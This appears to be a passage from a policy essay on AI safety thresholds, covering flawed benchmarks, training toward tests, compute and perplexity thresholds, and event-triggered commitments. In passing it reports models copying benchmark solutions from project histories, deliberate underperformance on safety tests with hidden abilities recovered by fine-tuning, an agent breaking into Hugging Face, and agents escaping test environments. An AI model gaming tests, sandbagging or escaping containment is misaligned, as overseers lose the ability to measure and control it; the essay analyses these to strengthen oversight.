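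OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but had withdrawn the advice by July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%, but the best models had reached 80.3%, so they must have passed some broken tasks. Some of the tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

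Faults can therefore raise or lower a score, and a safety margin that allows only for missed abilities won't correct for both. How people look for faults also affects which ones they find. The SWE-bench Verified audit covered problems that a model often failed, so it was well suited to finding unfair failures but would miss unfair passes among the other 362 problems.

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows that expert review isn't enough either. Epoch AI, which runs it, had mathematicians check a random sample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers had gone through the set, Epoch AI announced a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. As AI gets better at finding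 mistakes, a test that seemed sound when it was written into law may be found flawed by the time a model approaches the threshold.

Epoch AI handled the correction well by publishing a dated list of how many problems it had corrected and removed, and by keeping the old version available. But even a fair correction can push a model's score past a threshold. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. If a model had solved 20 of the original 50, and none of those 20 were among the seven removed, its score would rise from 40% to 46.5% with no change in the model. Anyone who sets a threshold of 45% should therefore state which version of the benchmark it refers to and whether a rescored result counts.

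In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra had come close to a Critical threshold. Such a rewrite may well improve the rules, but outsiders will trust it more if the old rules already specified who could change them and when.

### Training towards a test

Once developers know which test matters, they can train a model to do well on it. OpenAI had an unusual opportunity to do this with FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and has access to the problems and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but the holdout set gives Epoch AI a way to check. If a model scores 80% on the 250 questions OpenAI can see and only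 50% on the holdout set, it probably benefited from that access. With so few holdout questions, a gap of ten points could easily be luck.

Training on similar problems is harder to detect and isn't exactly cheating. A model trained on thousands of short research tasks may become very good at such tasks. Its score will be accurate but will be weaker evidence about whether it can do the rest of a researcher's job.

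With a safety threshold, the developer usually wants a low score, so it has an incentive to train the model to do badly on anything that resembles the test. Private tasks also help counter this, as does letting outside testers fine-tune the model, which often recovered deliberately hidden abilities in the password experiments.

### Precise measures of the wrong thing

A criterion that is almost impossible to dispute can still fail to identify dangerous models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two examples based on training compute: the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model exceeds these thresholds. But if better elicitation can be worth a fivefold increase in training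 compute, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations could be as capable as one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that AI companies agree on capability thresholds based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a passage of N tokens a total probability P, then

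perplexity = (1/P)^(1/N)

Lower perplexity is better. If a model gives a four-token passage a probability P of 1/256, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A rival model that gives the passage the same probability but splits it into eight tokens gets a perplexity of 2. So companies would have to agree on the text and how to count its length before comparing perplexities.

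InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, includes a similar caution from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own perplexity results, but InfoCom notes that they come from the company's internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

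Perplexity doesn't capture the effect of reasoning. This is a serious flaw in a safety measure, because a model could become much better at planning a cyberattack while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity, and concedes that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". OpenAI hasn't proposed a number for the first threshold.

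Its more specific condition for going past that threshold is that companies should focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Pachocki had called a week earlier for developers to agree on the necessary monitoring improvements before they cross each threshold. If they agreed, a company whose model had just crossed a threshold could no longer decide for itself how much monitoring was enough.

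### Commitments without general labels

Another way to avoid arguments about AGI is to write commitments that name the dangerous ability instead of using the term. When OpenAI ruled that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, people could question the evidence without having to agree on what intelligence is. They would have to agree on that to settle Brockman's claim about AGI.

Specific abilities are the better basis for most commitments, but a list of them covers only the dangers that people anticipated. A general measure can help if crossing its threshold only obliges the developer to run more tests. A government could require a full set of cyber, biology and persuasion tests for any model above a certain training compute. If the measure is crude, some harmless models would be tested unnecessarily, which is a much smaller mistake than an unnecessary pause.

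A commitment can also depend on an event. For example, a developer could promise to suspend a training run if one of its agents breaks into a computer outside the test environment. OpenAI gave two reasons for its new safeguards in August, the attack on Hugging Face and Astra's possible crossing of a capability threshold. The attack was easier to establish, because once a model has broken into another company, nobody has to estimate whether it could. People might still argue about how serious an incident was, or whether a person's careless instructions caused it.

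When a commitment is triggered by an event, someone may already have been hurt before it takes effect. Event triggers also reward poor monitoring, because a developer that monitors less will record fewer break-ins. Event-based commitments therefore work best for failures that are fairly common and recoverable, such as an agent escaping from a test, and only if the developer has to monitor its systems and report what it finds. For a biological weapon, the first event could be a pandemic, so the commitment has to depend on what the model can do, even though that is harder to establish.
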